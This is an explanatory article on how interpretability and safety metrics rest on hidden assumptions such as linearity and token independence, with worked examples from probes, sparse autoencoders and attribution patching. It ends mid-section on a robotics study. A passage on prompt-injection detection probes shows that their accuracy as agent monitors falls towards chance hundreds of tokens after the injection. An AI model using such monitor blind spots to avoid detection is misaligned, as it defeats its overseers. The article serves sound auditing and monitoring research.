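# Hidden Domain Assumptions in Interpretability and Safety Metrics, and How to Audit Them

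## What a score takes for granted about the thing it measures

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers that a training procedure adjusts. Developers choose the procedure, but nobody writes down how the finished network reaches an answer. People who want to explain such a network, or judge whether it is safe to release, therefore rely on scores, of which there are many. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) reviews only automatic scores for explanations, yet it identifies 362 relevant publications and sorts their contributions into 41 groups of similar metrics.

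A metric, or score, is a rule that turns observations of a model into a number. The number stands in for the construct, a property that is hard to observe directly, such as the accuracy of an explanation or a model's willingness to refuse harmful requests. In *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) stress that the link between a metric and its construct is neither unique nor exact, and that two metrics can target the same property and lead to different conclusions. The domain is the set of models, inputs and behaviours the score is applied to. A domain assumption is a structural fact about the domain that must hold for the score to track its construct.

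Body mass index is a familiar example from outside AI. The metric is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, the construct is excess body fat, and the domain is adults. The domain assumption is that people who are heavy for their height are heavy because of fat. This assumption can fail for weightlifters, because a BMI of 29 can come from muscle, and the score alone doesn't distinguish that from a 29 that comes from fat.

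### What the scores are applied to

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The model passes the sequence through a stack of layers. At every layer and token position, it computes an activation, a vector that often contains thousands of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current chat assistants, each layer adds its output to a running total. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of work on the internal mechanisms of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that this lets researchers split the computation into additive contributions from individual components.

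A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from activations. The researcher collects activations from inputs with and without the property, fits the classifier to some of them and reports its accuracy on the rest. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

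Researchers use interventions to study what a model uses. Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another run, typically on a slightly altered input, and measures how the output changes. If M measures performance, such as the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, the effect of the patched part is M in the normal run minus M in the patched run. Patching many parts in turn can yield a circuit, a subset of the network's components said to carry out a task. In one well-known circuit, two kinds of component together continue a repeated sequence. After A B C A B, for example, they retrieve C.

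Faithfulness is how closely an explanation or circuit reproduces what the full model does. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can easily have one without the other. Their worst case is a judge reading a convincing but unfaithful explanation of why a program predicts that a defendant will reoffend.

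A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, matches one recognisable concept. They score an SAE by how well its sums reproduce the original activations and by how well short written descriptions of its features predict when those features become active.

Some safety scores don't use the model's internals. One is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts to elicit forbidden output that count as successful. It depends on which attempts are made and on the judge that counts the successes, so its construct validity (whether it measures the safety property its users have in mind) needs checking too.

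### Noise, contamination and gaming

Scores also go wrong because of noise, which is variation from one run of the measurement to the next. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) examines the scores for written feature descriptions and finds that rankings of features shift with choices in the evaluation pipeline. It explicitly addresses reliability, meaning consistency, not validity. More data or a fixed pipeline will reduce noise, but neither helps when a domain assumption is broken. In that case, more data only gives a more precise estimate of a misleading value.

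Test data are contaminated when they give away the answer. The test items may have been in the model's training data, or the way the test was built may contain a clue. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) documents such a clue in the data used to judge feature descriptions. On every stored set of one common test format, a rule that used only how the data were constructed, and never the description, beat the language models that had done the judging. Better test data can fix contamination, but a score whose domain assumption doesn't hold is misleading even on clean data.

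Gaming requires someone, or some optimisation process, to raise the score without improving the property. The documentation card that Gipiškis and Kurasova propose has separate entries for assumptions, gaming risk and known failure cases, and their worked example, the deletion test, shows why. The test removes the input features that an explanation ranks highest and records how far the model's confidence falls. It assumes that the replacement, such as grey pixels or a blur, is neutral. A method could game the test by picking features whose removal makes the image look unnatural, so that confidence falls for the wrong reason. The test can also fail without gaming. If two features carry the same information and only one is removed, the model can still use the other, and a good explanation gets a bad score.

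### A property that no linear rule can read

A toy case isolates the problem. Suppose an activation consists of two bits, a and b, and all four combinations are equally likely. The property of interest is their exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1. The last column shows the answers given by the rule "answer 1 if a + b is more than ½", which is as accurate as any linear rule can be.

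| a | b | Exclusive-or | Linear rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

No choice of weights gets more than three of the four rows right. A linear rule computes ua + vb + c and outputs 1 if the total is positive. To get every row right, it would need c ≤ 0, v + c > 0, u + c > 0 and u + v + c ≤ 0. Adding the two middle conditions gives u + v + 2c > 0, but adding the first and last gives u + v + 2c ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so at least one row is always wrong.

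In practice a probe would probably score below 75%. Neither bit alone correlates with the exclusive-or, so standard fitting methods push both weights towards zero, and accuracy ends up near chance, 50%. The activation still holds all the information. The exclusive-or equals a + b − 2ab, so a probe with one extra term for the product ab reads it perfectly.

So a low score can mean either that the property is absent or that it is present in a form the score does not detect. Barez and colleagues make the same point about probes in general, and list "not encoded" among the conclusions nobody should draw from low accuracy.

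Something very close to the toy case happened with a real network. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) tests whether the activations of a model trained on Othello move sequences contain the state of the board. Linear probes did poorly. Non-linear probes made far fewer errors, and this advantage almost vanished on a network with randomised weights, which suggested that training had produced the information they found. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed for "my colour" against "opponent's colour" instead of black against white, and linear probes then worked. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, give the linear probes' accuracy as 62–75% for black against white and 99% for "my colour" against "opponent's colour".

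Nanda explains in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that this happens because the model plays both sides. The network contained the information about the board all along, but a disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "not mine" on white's turn, which is the exclusive-or pattern with the labels swapped.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) gives a rough indication of how often linear readouts fail. They failed in 10 of its 72 combinations of model and task. A simple linear readout through the model's own output layer worked in 61, and a slightly adjusted version worked in one more. Of the remaining ten, five needed a non-linear probe, and none of the readouts tried worked in the other five.

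The toy case exaggerates in one respect, because real activations have far more than two numbers. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites an observation that linear directions for the exclusive-or of two input features are common in real models. This is unsurprising, because adding a third number equal to ab means the four cases no longer lie in a flat plane, so a linear rule can split them into any two groups. Almost any third number that depends non-linearly on the bits will also work, including one produced by random weights.

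### Two directions of error

That last possibility is a problem in itself. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, fed two known quantities through a fixed random transformation into a small network, then tried to recover them with a linear readout. With about 100 units, the readout worked as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. They then reversed the test and measured how much of the variation in the activations the two quantities could explain. The figure was over 99% in a trained network with 1,024 units and a training penalty on large weights, but it levelled off at about 20% in the untrained networks.

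A false pass is a good score where the construct is absent, and a false alarm is a bad score where it is present. The untrained network's high readout score is a false pass if the construct is "the network is organised around these quantities", but it is correct if the construct is only "a linear readout exists". The Othello probes for black and white gave a false alarm, because they scored badly even though the model tracks the board.

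Whether the error is called a false pass or a false fail therefore depends on the claim, and in safety work the claim is often that something is absent. A developer might offer low probe accuracy as evidence that a model lacks some dangerous piece of knowledge, which makes low accuracy the good score. If the knowledge is present in exclusive-or form, the probe fails to detect it for the same reason as before, and the result is a false pass, the more dangerous of the two errors when a release depends on it.

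Four domain assumptions recur across scores of very different kinds:

- Linearity: effects add up, so that the effect of two changes together is the sum of their separate effects, and a property corresponds to a fixed direction among the activations.
- Locality: the causes of a behaviour, and the consequences of an intervention, stay within the part of the network or input that the score covers.
- Stable token positions: the same position number holds the same kind of content in every example, so that averaging or patching at that position compares like with like.
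- Rigidity: the objects under comparison keep their shape, so that once a shift or rotation has lined them up, any remaining difference is a real one.

Each of these assumptions can hold for neural networks in some cases and fail in others. The survey by Lee and colleagues argues that a claim of linearity has a definite meaning only for a particular model, layer, feature and data set. One of their examples is GloVe, an older system that gives each word a fixed vector and solves analogies ("king" is to "queen" as "man" is to what?) by adding and subtracting vectors. It reportedly got 75% right on earlier analogy tests and under 30% on a larger one. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an SAE feature for refusal that was identified from chat-formatted text but failed to carry over when the same model received ordinary web text. An assumption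 that someone else has checked may therefore need checking again when the model, layer, feature or data changes.

### Why the output gives no warning

Software stops with an error when a file is missing or two lists differ in length, but not when a linear probe is fitted to a property with an exclusive-or form. Fitting the probe finds the best linear rule, and every dataset has one, even if it predicts poorly. The resulting accuracy can be 50% whether the activation contains nothing relevant or both bits in full. Error bars don't distinguish these cases, because they describe how much the accuracy would vary on a fresh sample of the same kind.

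There is usually no known correct explanation to compare against, either. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that having one would require knowing the model's internal reasoning, which the explanation is supposed to reveal. Human judgment doesn't solve this problem. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model they would not need one. Detecting a misleading score therefore requires a separate check.

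An auditor first reads a score's assumptions off its formula and enters them in an assumption ledger, a written list with a test and a result for each. The auditor then tests linearity, first of effects and then of stored information, followed by locality, token positions and rigidity. Refusal rates, attack success rates and detector scores need their own checks. Next, the auditor runs a null control, which applies the score to a case where the construct is known to be absent, such as an untrained network. After these checks, the auditor decides whether to rely on the score and reports the ledger along with the decision.

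## Reading the assumptions off the formula

Body mass index divides weight by height squared. This is harmless only if, among equally fat people, weight grows with the square of height. Someone who is 1.60 m tall and weighs 64 kg has a BMI of 25. If this person were enlarged by 20% in every direction, with the same proportions and the same share of fat, their weight would grow with volume, by a factor of 1.2³, to about 111 kg. At the new height of 1.92 m, their BMI would be 30. So the formula assumes that tall people are slimmer than enlarged short people. Anyone can find this assumption without collecting data, which are needed only to measure how far off it is.

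An audit starts with the score's definition. For each operation in it, such as a sum, division or cut-off, the auditor asks what must be true of the domain for that operation not to make the score misleading.

### Six operations to look for

Summing assumes that the parts contribute separately, and averaging assumes that they are interchangeable. If a circuit's average faithfulness over 100 prompts is 80%, the circuit may reproduce 80% of the model's behaviour on every prompt, or all of it on 80 prompts and none on the other 20. Positive and negative terms can also cancel. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure how strongly pairs of SAE features reinforce or oppose each other when both are active. They note that the net total can be zero even when both effects are large, so they also total each effect separately.

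A gradient is the slope of the output at one point, so a score that multiplies the gradient by the size of a change assumes that the output is linear over the whole change. A formula that uses a fixed index, such as "token 7 of every prompt", assumes that corresponding tokens have the same position in every prompt, but one extra adjective earlier in the sentence can shift them.

Baselines are harder to spot because they often look neutral. Many scores compare the model with a reference state in which some part is supposedly absent, often by setting an activation to zero. If the activation normally lies between 4 and 6, zero is no more neutral than the grey pixels in the deletion test.

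Alignment steps, such as rotating one set of activations onto another or subtracting an average, remove some differences before a comparison, so the score cannot reflect them. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) compares the codes of tokens within short stories, where a code is the list of feature strengths that an SAE assigns to one token. It first subtracts the average code, which removes whatever the tokens share. That makes sense for finding the boundaries between events, but it also removes any theme that runs evenly through a whole story.

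Finally, a threshold, like any fitted rule, assumes that the conditions of use match those in which it was chosen. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, trained probes to detect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. They fitted each probe at the last token of the suspicious passage and applied it, without retraining, up to 350 tokens later. Probes on ordinary SAE features did very well at the passage, but their accuracy fell towards chance with distance. An agent may act on an injected instruction hundreds of tokens after reading it, so accuracy at the passage overstates how useful such a probe would be as a monitor.

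### A penalty that adds up over tokens

Some assumptions only become visible after a few lines of algebra. The sparsity penalty in SAE training is one of these.

An SAE that could use its whole dictionary at once would reconstruct activations easily and explain very little, so training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features. Write x_t for the activation at token t, z_t for its code and D for the dictionary, so that Dz_t is the reconstruction. For a text of T tokens, training minimises

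Σ_t ‖x_t − Dz_t‖² + λ Σ_t R(z_t)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. In the second, R measures how much of the dictionary the code uses, and λ sets how heavily that use is penalized. Several SAE designs are named after the function that switches features on. In a ReLU SAE, R is the sum of the feature strengths, and in a JumpReLU SAE it is the number of active features.

None of this looks like a claim about language. Lubana and colleagues find one by reading the expression as a problem in probability. Suppose someone wants the most probable codes, given the activations. By Bayes' rule, this means maximising

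P(x_1, …, x_T | z_1, …, z_T) × P(z_1, …, z_T)

The first factor is how well the codes account for the activations. The second, the prior, is how plausible the codes were before anyone looked at the activations. Maximising a product is the same as minimising the sum of the negative logarithms of its factors. If reconstruction errors behave like Gaussian noise, the negative logarithm of the first factor is the squared error, up to constants. The penalty must then be the negative logarithm of the prior:

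−log P(z_1, …, z_T) = λ Σ_t R(z_t) + constant

Undoing the logarithm turns the sum into a product:

P(z_1, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z_1)) × exp(−λR(z_2)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T))

The prior splits into one factor per token, which makes the tokens independent. Knowing which concepts are active at token 1 gives no information about token 2. Because t appears only as a label, the factors are also identical, and the codes at token 5 and token 500 come from the same distribution. The number of active features therefore has the same distribution at every token, an assumption that Lubana and colleagues call time-invariant sparsity.

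Suppose R counts active features and λ is 1. A passage about Harry Potter might need the same three features at each of ten tokens, for a total penalty of 30. A ten-token passage that needs three new features at every token has the same penalty. The objective does not lower the penalty when features persist across tokens, although such continuity is normal in language.

Two other common designs limit the count directly instead of using a penalty. A TopK SAE keeps the K strongest features at every token, while a BatchTopK SAE keeps K per token on average over a batch. Lubana and colleagues rewrite both limits as sums over tokens, so the same argument applies. The assumption is strictest for TopK, which fixes the count at every token. BatchTopK can use more features on one token if it uses fewer on another, and ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs can activate extra features wherever the gain in accuracy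 outweighs the penalty.

A prior is also only a preference, which the data can override. Luo and colleagues compared real documents with sequences made by joining sentences from different documents. After a feature of a standard SAE became active, the model's later activations stayed aligned with that feature's direction for longer in the real documents, so standard SAEs do find directions that carry lasting information. But treating tokens as independent still leaves out information that would improve the reconstruction, because codes from earlier tokens helped to reconstruct later activations when they came from the real preceding text, and only then.

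### When concepts outgrow the budget

The assumption of equal counts is most harmful when activations need more features than the budget allows. Suppose an SAE may use one feature per token, but the activations near some point vary in two independent directions. A single feature can only get stronger or weaker, so its reconstructions lie along a line, but the activations fill a patch of a plane. To keep the error low, the SAE has to use different features for neighboring parts of the patch.

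Lubana and colleagues prove the general case in the same way. Reconstructions from a fixed set of K active features span at most K dimensions. If nearby activations vary in more than K dimensions, no fixed set can reconstruct them all well, so the active set has to change somewhere nearby. Two almost identical activations can then receive codes with different active features. Anyone who reads the codes as lists of concepts will see one concept vanish and another appear, even though the model's state has hardly changed.

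Lubana and colleagues tested whether activations spread over more dimensions as a text goes on, using two openly available language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They took activations at the same position in many texts, averaged the squared cosine similarity over all pairs, and used one divided by that average as an estimate of dimension. If the activations spread evenly over k perpendicular directions, the estimate is k. The estimate rose steadily with position, but stayed nearly constant after they shuffled the positions within each text. The 500 preceding activations could also account for up to 80% of the variance in the current one. For comparison, 500 random directions would capture about 22% in Gemma-2-2B, whose activations contain 2,304 numbers.

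The second result is strong evidence against independence. The first is weaker evidence against equal counts, because the estimate pools many texts. If every text had exactly one active concept at token 500, but 100 different concepts were equally common across the collection, the estimate would be 100. A rising estimate can therefore mean that texts become more different from one another as they go on, or that individual activations hold more concepts, and only an increase within individual activations would exhaust a per-token budget. The estimate also depends on a domain assumption, that activations are sums of nearly perpendicular directions from a fixed dictionary.

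The effect of a tight budget on the features themselves is clearer. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, trained SAEs on synthetic data with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE trained with a budget of 5 had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while an SAE given the correct features and the same budget had an error of 4.88. The trained SAE achieved its lower error by blending features that tend to occur together. In a smaller test with two features active on average, an SAE that started with the correct features moved away from them during training even with a budget of 1.8.

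Researchers routinely rank SAEs by reconstruction error at a given number of active features. In this case, that ranks the wrong dictionary above the right one. The problem may be common. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that around 200 active features is suitable for the layers they examined in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, and a quick search of public SAEs found many with fewer than 100. If the number of active concepts also grows with context, no fixed number of active features can be right throughout, since one that suits token 20 will be too small by token 2,000.

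### Replacing the assumption

Lubana and colleagues propose an alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into a part predicted from earlier tokens and a novel part. It makes the prediction using attention, the mechanism transformers use to combine information across positions, and encodes the novel part with an ordinary sparse code. Only the novel part now has to be independent over time, and they acknowledge that even this assumption may be false.

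On web text, the method's reconstruction error in Gemma-2-2B matched that of a BatchTopK SAE (0.139 on a normalised scale), but the codes were quite different. When Lubana and colleagues separated activations into slow-changing and fast-changing components, the predicted code had a similarity of 0.75 to the slow one, where 1 is a perfect match. Standard SAEs scored 0.35–0.37 on the slow component and 0.54 on the fast one. Another test gave the model a long random walk over a grid of nine words, from which it learned which words were neighbours. For four of the nine words, editing the model's activation through the predicted code shifted its next-word predictions to that word's neighbours. The same edit through standard SAE codes almost never worked.

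The equal reconstruction error deserves some suspicion, because the predicted part has no sparsity limit. Luo and colleagues, who were promoting a rival design, compared the methods using dictionaries of 16,384 features and the same amount of training data. In Gemma-2-2B, Temporal Feature Analysis explained 62% of the variance and a BatchTopK SAE explained 73%. When they limited each method to its 20 largest entries per token, the figures fell to 29% and 72%. Temporal Feature Analysis normally reconstructs from about 3,700 non-zero entries per token, and its attention module adds about a billion parameters. Luo and colleagues' own design keeps a sparse code and learns how quickly each feature's influence should fade. It explained 73% of the variance, and 69% with only the 20 largest entries.

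I would still take the original measurements as good evidence that standard SAE codes underrepresent slow-changing information. 

The layer also matters. About 81% of the way through Llama-3.1-8B, the novel part became the main contributor, and Lubana and colleagues suggest that the assumptions of ordinary SAEs may suit deep layers better than early or middle ones.

### Each design presupposes a geometry

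The step that switches features on also carries assumptions. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives them from where in activation space a feature can be active. A ReLU feature, like a linear probe, is active only on one side of a flat boundary. It can therefore respond to one concept and nothing else only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all others. JumpReLU features have the same limitation.

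In a TopK SAE, only the K features with the largest activations stay active on each token, so the region where a feature is active is a set of wedges rather than half of the space. This suits concepts that differ in angle. But K is the same for every token, which assumes that every concept needs the same number of dimensions. The number probably varies, since Hindupur and colleagues cite evidence that truth takes up one direction in some models, while the days of the week form a circle in two dimensions.

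They tested both predictions on synthetic clusters, each representing a concept. In the first experiment, the clusters lay in a plane at different distances from the origin, and no straight line could separate the nearer ones from the rest. They measured performance by F1 score, which is 1 when a feature is active for every member of a cluster and for nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs reached 1 on a cluster that a line could separate from the others, but never exceeded 0.5 on a cluster that no line could separate. TopK did rather poorly on both.

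The second experiment used five clusters with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. The TopK error fell below 20% of a cluster's variance only when K exceeded that cluster's dimension. The other designs stayed below 20% for nearly all clusters because they could activate more features for clusters with more dimensions.

Synthetic clusters show that these failures can happen, but not how often. Results from a real vision model were consistent with the synthetic ones. On images from ten classes, the F1 scores of ReLU and JumpReLU features varied from class to class, and the best features came from SpaDE, which Hindupur and colleagues designed to avoid both assumptions. SpaDE activates features according to the distance between an activation and a set of learned reference points. It therefore assumes that distance separates concepts, and the experiments covered only concepts that exclude one another.

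*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes more generally between methods that treat concepts as directions and those that treat them as points. A feature that is a direction can grow without limit, and the reconstruction grows with it, while a reconstruction built from points stays inside the region they enclose. Standard SAEs treat concepts as directions, so their features show only what looks like a direction in the model. A concept's absence from the feature list is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

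### The assumption ledger

The ledger collects these readings in a form that someone else can check. A blank one needs four columns, plus a fifth for results once the tests have run:

| Operation | Assumption | Where it would fail | Cheapest test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One step of the formula | What must be true of the domain for the step to be harmless | A specific model, layer or kind of input | The least costly measurement that could prove the assumption wrong |

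The third column keeps the second one honest. An auditor who cannot name a case where an assumption would fail has probably stated it too vaguely to test. For an SAE that someone wants to use as an inventory of a model's concepts, the entries might look like this:

| Operation | Assumption | Where it would fail | Cheapest test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add the penalty over tokens | Concepts at different tokens are independent | Stories and dialogue, especially in middle layers | Check whether earlier codes reduce the error on later tokens, in real and in spliced documents |
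| Apply one budget at every token | Equally many concepts are active at every token | Late in long contexts | Plot reconstruction error against token position |
| Rank SAEs by error at a fixed count | Lower error means more accurate features | Budgets below the true number of active concepts | Compare the overlap between feature directions across several budgets |
| Switch a feature on when a weighted sum is positive | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest | Concepts that differ in magnitude or form a circle | On a labelled concept, compare a linear probe with a non-linear one |
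| Keep the same K for every concept | All concepts have the same dimension | One-dimensional and many-dimensional concepts in the same layer | Compute reconstruction error separately for each labelled concept |

The overlap test in the third row comes from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of feature directions. In their synthetic data, the average was lowest at the correct budget. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, it was almost flat over a wide range of budgets, so they recommend the test mainly for ruling out budgets that are clearly too low. The test also requires training several SAEs, so it takes more compute than any other in the table. And it gives every pair equal weight, regardless of how often the two features are active together, although Costa and Tolooshams note that overlapping features do not interfere if they are never active together.

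## Testing whether a linear estimate of an effect is accurate

Attribution patching is a common way to search a large network for the parts behind a behaviour. It estimates each part's effect by multiplying a gradient by the size of a change, which assumes that each effect is linear. This assumption is unusually easy to test, because activation patching measures the true effect of any single part.

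### One gradient instead of thousands of runs

A good model continues the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives a corrupted prompt with the answer "John". An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel. To find which heads matter, a researcher can patch them one at a time, replacing each head's output with its output from the corrupted run, and record how far the preference for "Mary" falls. Each patch requires one complete run of the model, called a forward pass.

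Nanda's *Attribution Patching* proposes a shortcut and estimates how much compute it saves on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 25 heads. Exact patching of every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 48 × 25 × 100 = 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes gradients and uses about as much compute as two forward passes. It therefore needs roughly 30,000 times less compute. Exact patching is infeasible for individual neurons because there are so many of them. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron-position combinations in Chinchilla 70B for a single 1,024-token prompt.

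Write a for a component's activation in the normal run, a′ for its activation in the corrupted run, and M(a) for the model's performance as a function of that activation, with the prompt fixed. The true effect is M(a) − M(a′). Taylor's theorem expands the second term around the first:

M(a′) = M(a) + ∇M(a)·(a′ − a) + ½(a′ − a)ᵀH(a′ − a) + …

Here ∇M(a) is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope itself changes. Dropping everything after the gradient term and rearranging gives the attribution-patching estimate:

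M(a) − M(a′) ≈ ∇M(a)·(a − a′)

The linear estimate saves compute because one backward pass yields ∇M for every component at once, but it is inexact because it drops the higher-order terms. The first dropped term grows with the square of the change. This fits Nanda's experience that the estimate is decent for small activations, such as one head's output, and bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream (the running total passed from layer to layer).

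### Where the slope misleads

Suppose the output is tanh(a), which is steep near zero and flattens towards 1 and −1. The clean activation is 3 and the corrupted one is 0, so the true effect is tanh(3) − tanh(0) = 0.995. The slope of tanh at a is 1 − tanh²(a), which is 0.0099 at 3 and 1 at 0. The linear estimate is the slope times the change of 3, which gives 0.03 using the slope at the clean activation and 3.0 using the slope at the corrupted one.

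Kramár and colleagues take the gradient in the normal run and Nanda takes it in the corrupted run, so the same component could appear to have no effect in one study and three times its true effect in another. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses the gradient halfway between the two states for its theory. In the tanh case this gives 0.54, which is better but still about half the true effect.

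Real networks have flat regions of the same kind. An attention head distributes a fixed amount of attention over the earlier tokens. Once nearly all of it is on one token, a small change in the head's inputs barely changes that distribution, although replacing the inputs might. Kramár and colleagues found that linear estimates missed many components among these inputs. They also describe how an estimate can miss a component whose effects nearly cancel. If a component contributes +10 directly and −9 through later layers, its true effect is 1. If the estimate for the second part is −9.9, a 10% error, the estimated total is 0.1.

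The choice of metric can also make the estimate useless. KL divergence measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the normal model's. In the normal run this divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so its slope is zero in every direction and every component's estimated effect is zero, whatever its actual effect.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that an auditor cannot identify inaccurate linear estimates by examining only the component itself, because the curvature that matters comes from the rest of the network downstream. This downstream curvature was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature at the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Corrections based on the local curvature made the estimates far worse.

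They instead propose a reliability score, which is the size of the first dropped term divided by the size of the estimate. In GPT-2, one head ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by estimate, and its reliability score of 1.32 was well above their warning level of 0.3. On Pythia-410M, that level caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and about two-thirds of those flags were unnecessary.

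The reliability score can also miss errors, as the tanh case shows. At an input of 3, the score is about 3, which is a clear warning. At an input of 0, the score is exactly 0 because tanh has no curvature there, yet the estimate is three times too large.

### A weak match that still gave useful rankings

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied the estimate to edges, the connections between components, and called the method edge attribution patching. They compared the estimates with exact effects on a small model that completes Python documentation. A straight line accounted for only 27% of the variation (R² = 0.27). Its slope was 0.53, which they took to mean that the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. When they gradually changed one outlying edge from its clean value to its corrupted value, performance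 followed a curve whose initial slope overstated the total change.

Even so, the rankings were useful. Earlier researchers had worked out circuits for three tasks by hand. Keeping the edges with the largest estimates recovered these circuits better overall than ACDC, a slower search based on exact patching, and did better on two of the three tasks.

The two results are compatible because most edges have almost no effect, and a ranking only has to separate those edges from the rest. In the John-and-Mary task, only six edges outside the known circuit had estimates beyond ±0.25. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-made circuits are an imperfect standard, and recommend running the exact search on the edges the ranking keeps.

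### Repairs that change the slope

Integrated gradients replaces the slope at one end with the average slope along the way:

M(a) − M(a′) = (a − a′)·∫₀¹ ∇M(a′ + t(a − a′)) dt

This is exact for a smooth M, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice, we approximate the integral using the slopes at a few points. The slopes of tanh at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 are 0.786, 0.181 and 0.027. Their average is 0.331, and multiplying by 3 gives 0.994.

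Doing this separately for each component saves no compute, because ten points need ten forward and ten backward passes, while an exact patch needs one forward pass. Zhang and Wang estimate that the per-component version takes about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion parameters or more. The correction they prefer, which computes the first term the linear estimate drops, takes one forward and two backward passes per component. For a short list of suspect heads, exact patching is therefore more accurate than either correction and uses less compute.

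*EAP-IG*, the version in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), avoids this extra computation by blending the clean and corrupted inputs, so that each step scores every edge at once. This also avoids the problem of KL divergence having zero slope. But blending the inputs changes all the components together, so the average slope may not equal the effect of changing only the one being scored.

Relevance patching keeps the single backward pass and changes the rules for computing it. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, multiply the change in activation by a coefficient that treats several non-linear steps as if they were linear:

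- Normalisation divides the running total by a measure of its size. The rule holds the divisor fixed.
- The activation functions GELU and SiLU multiply their input by a factor that depends on the input. The rule holds the factor fixed.
- Gates multiply two signals together. The rule gives each signal half of the credit.

Another rule holds attention weights fixed, but their experiments did not use it. They tested eight models on 100 prompt pairs from the John-and-Mary task. The table gives the correlation with exact patching for four of them, first for attribution patching and then for relevance patching. MLPs are the blocks of neurons that alternate with attention.

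| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

The gains for MLP outputs are very large in the GPT-2 models. But the table also shows that results in one model don't reliably predict results in another. Attribution patching was almost perfect for attention outputs in GPT-2 small but poor in GPT-2 large, and relevance patching did much worse in Qwen2-7B than in any other model in the table.

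The tanh example suggests that the repair works when the corrupted value is 0 and can fail otherwise. Holding the factor fixed amounts to using the slope of the line from zero to the activation. For tanh at 3, that slope is 0.332. The corrupted value in the example is 0, so the estimate is 0.995, which is exactly right. If the corrupted value were 1, the estimate would be 0.66 and the true effect 0.23.

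Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, did hold attention weights fixed. In almost every setting on Llama 3.1 8B, relevance patching with one backward pass found better circuits than integrated gradients with ten. But they judged whole circuits by their faithfulness, which does not establish that each component's estimate is accurate. Fixing the attention weights also discards any effect that comes from changing where the model attends.

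An auditor can't validate one repair by checking it against the other, because the two can disagree widely. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran relevance patching and EAP-IG on the same examples and found an average rank correlation of only 0.36 between their scores. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23% of their combined components, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. At least one method must be ranking many components wrongly, and an auditor needs exact effects to tell which.

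### Two robot models, one estimate

The clearest warning against applying one model's results to another comes from robotics. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) studies GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, two models that control robots using camera images and a written instruction. In each, a vision-language model processes the images and instruction, and an action module converts the result into movements.

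They drew 10,000 time steps from recorded demonstrations of ten tasks and corrupted the instructions in five ways: synonyms, more general words, reversed directions ("left" for "right"), objects absent from the scene, and no instruction at all. For each layer of the action module, they estimated how much corrupting that layer's attention output changed the squared error between the predicted movement and the original demonstration. They then ran exact patching on a subset of layers and compared the results with the estimates.

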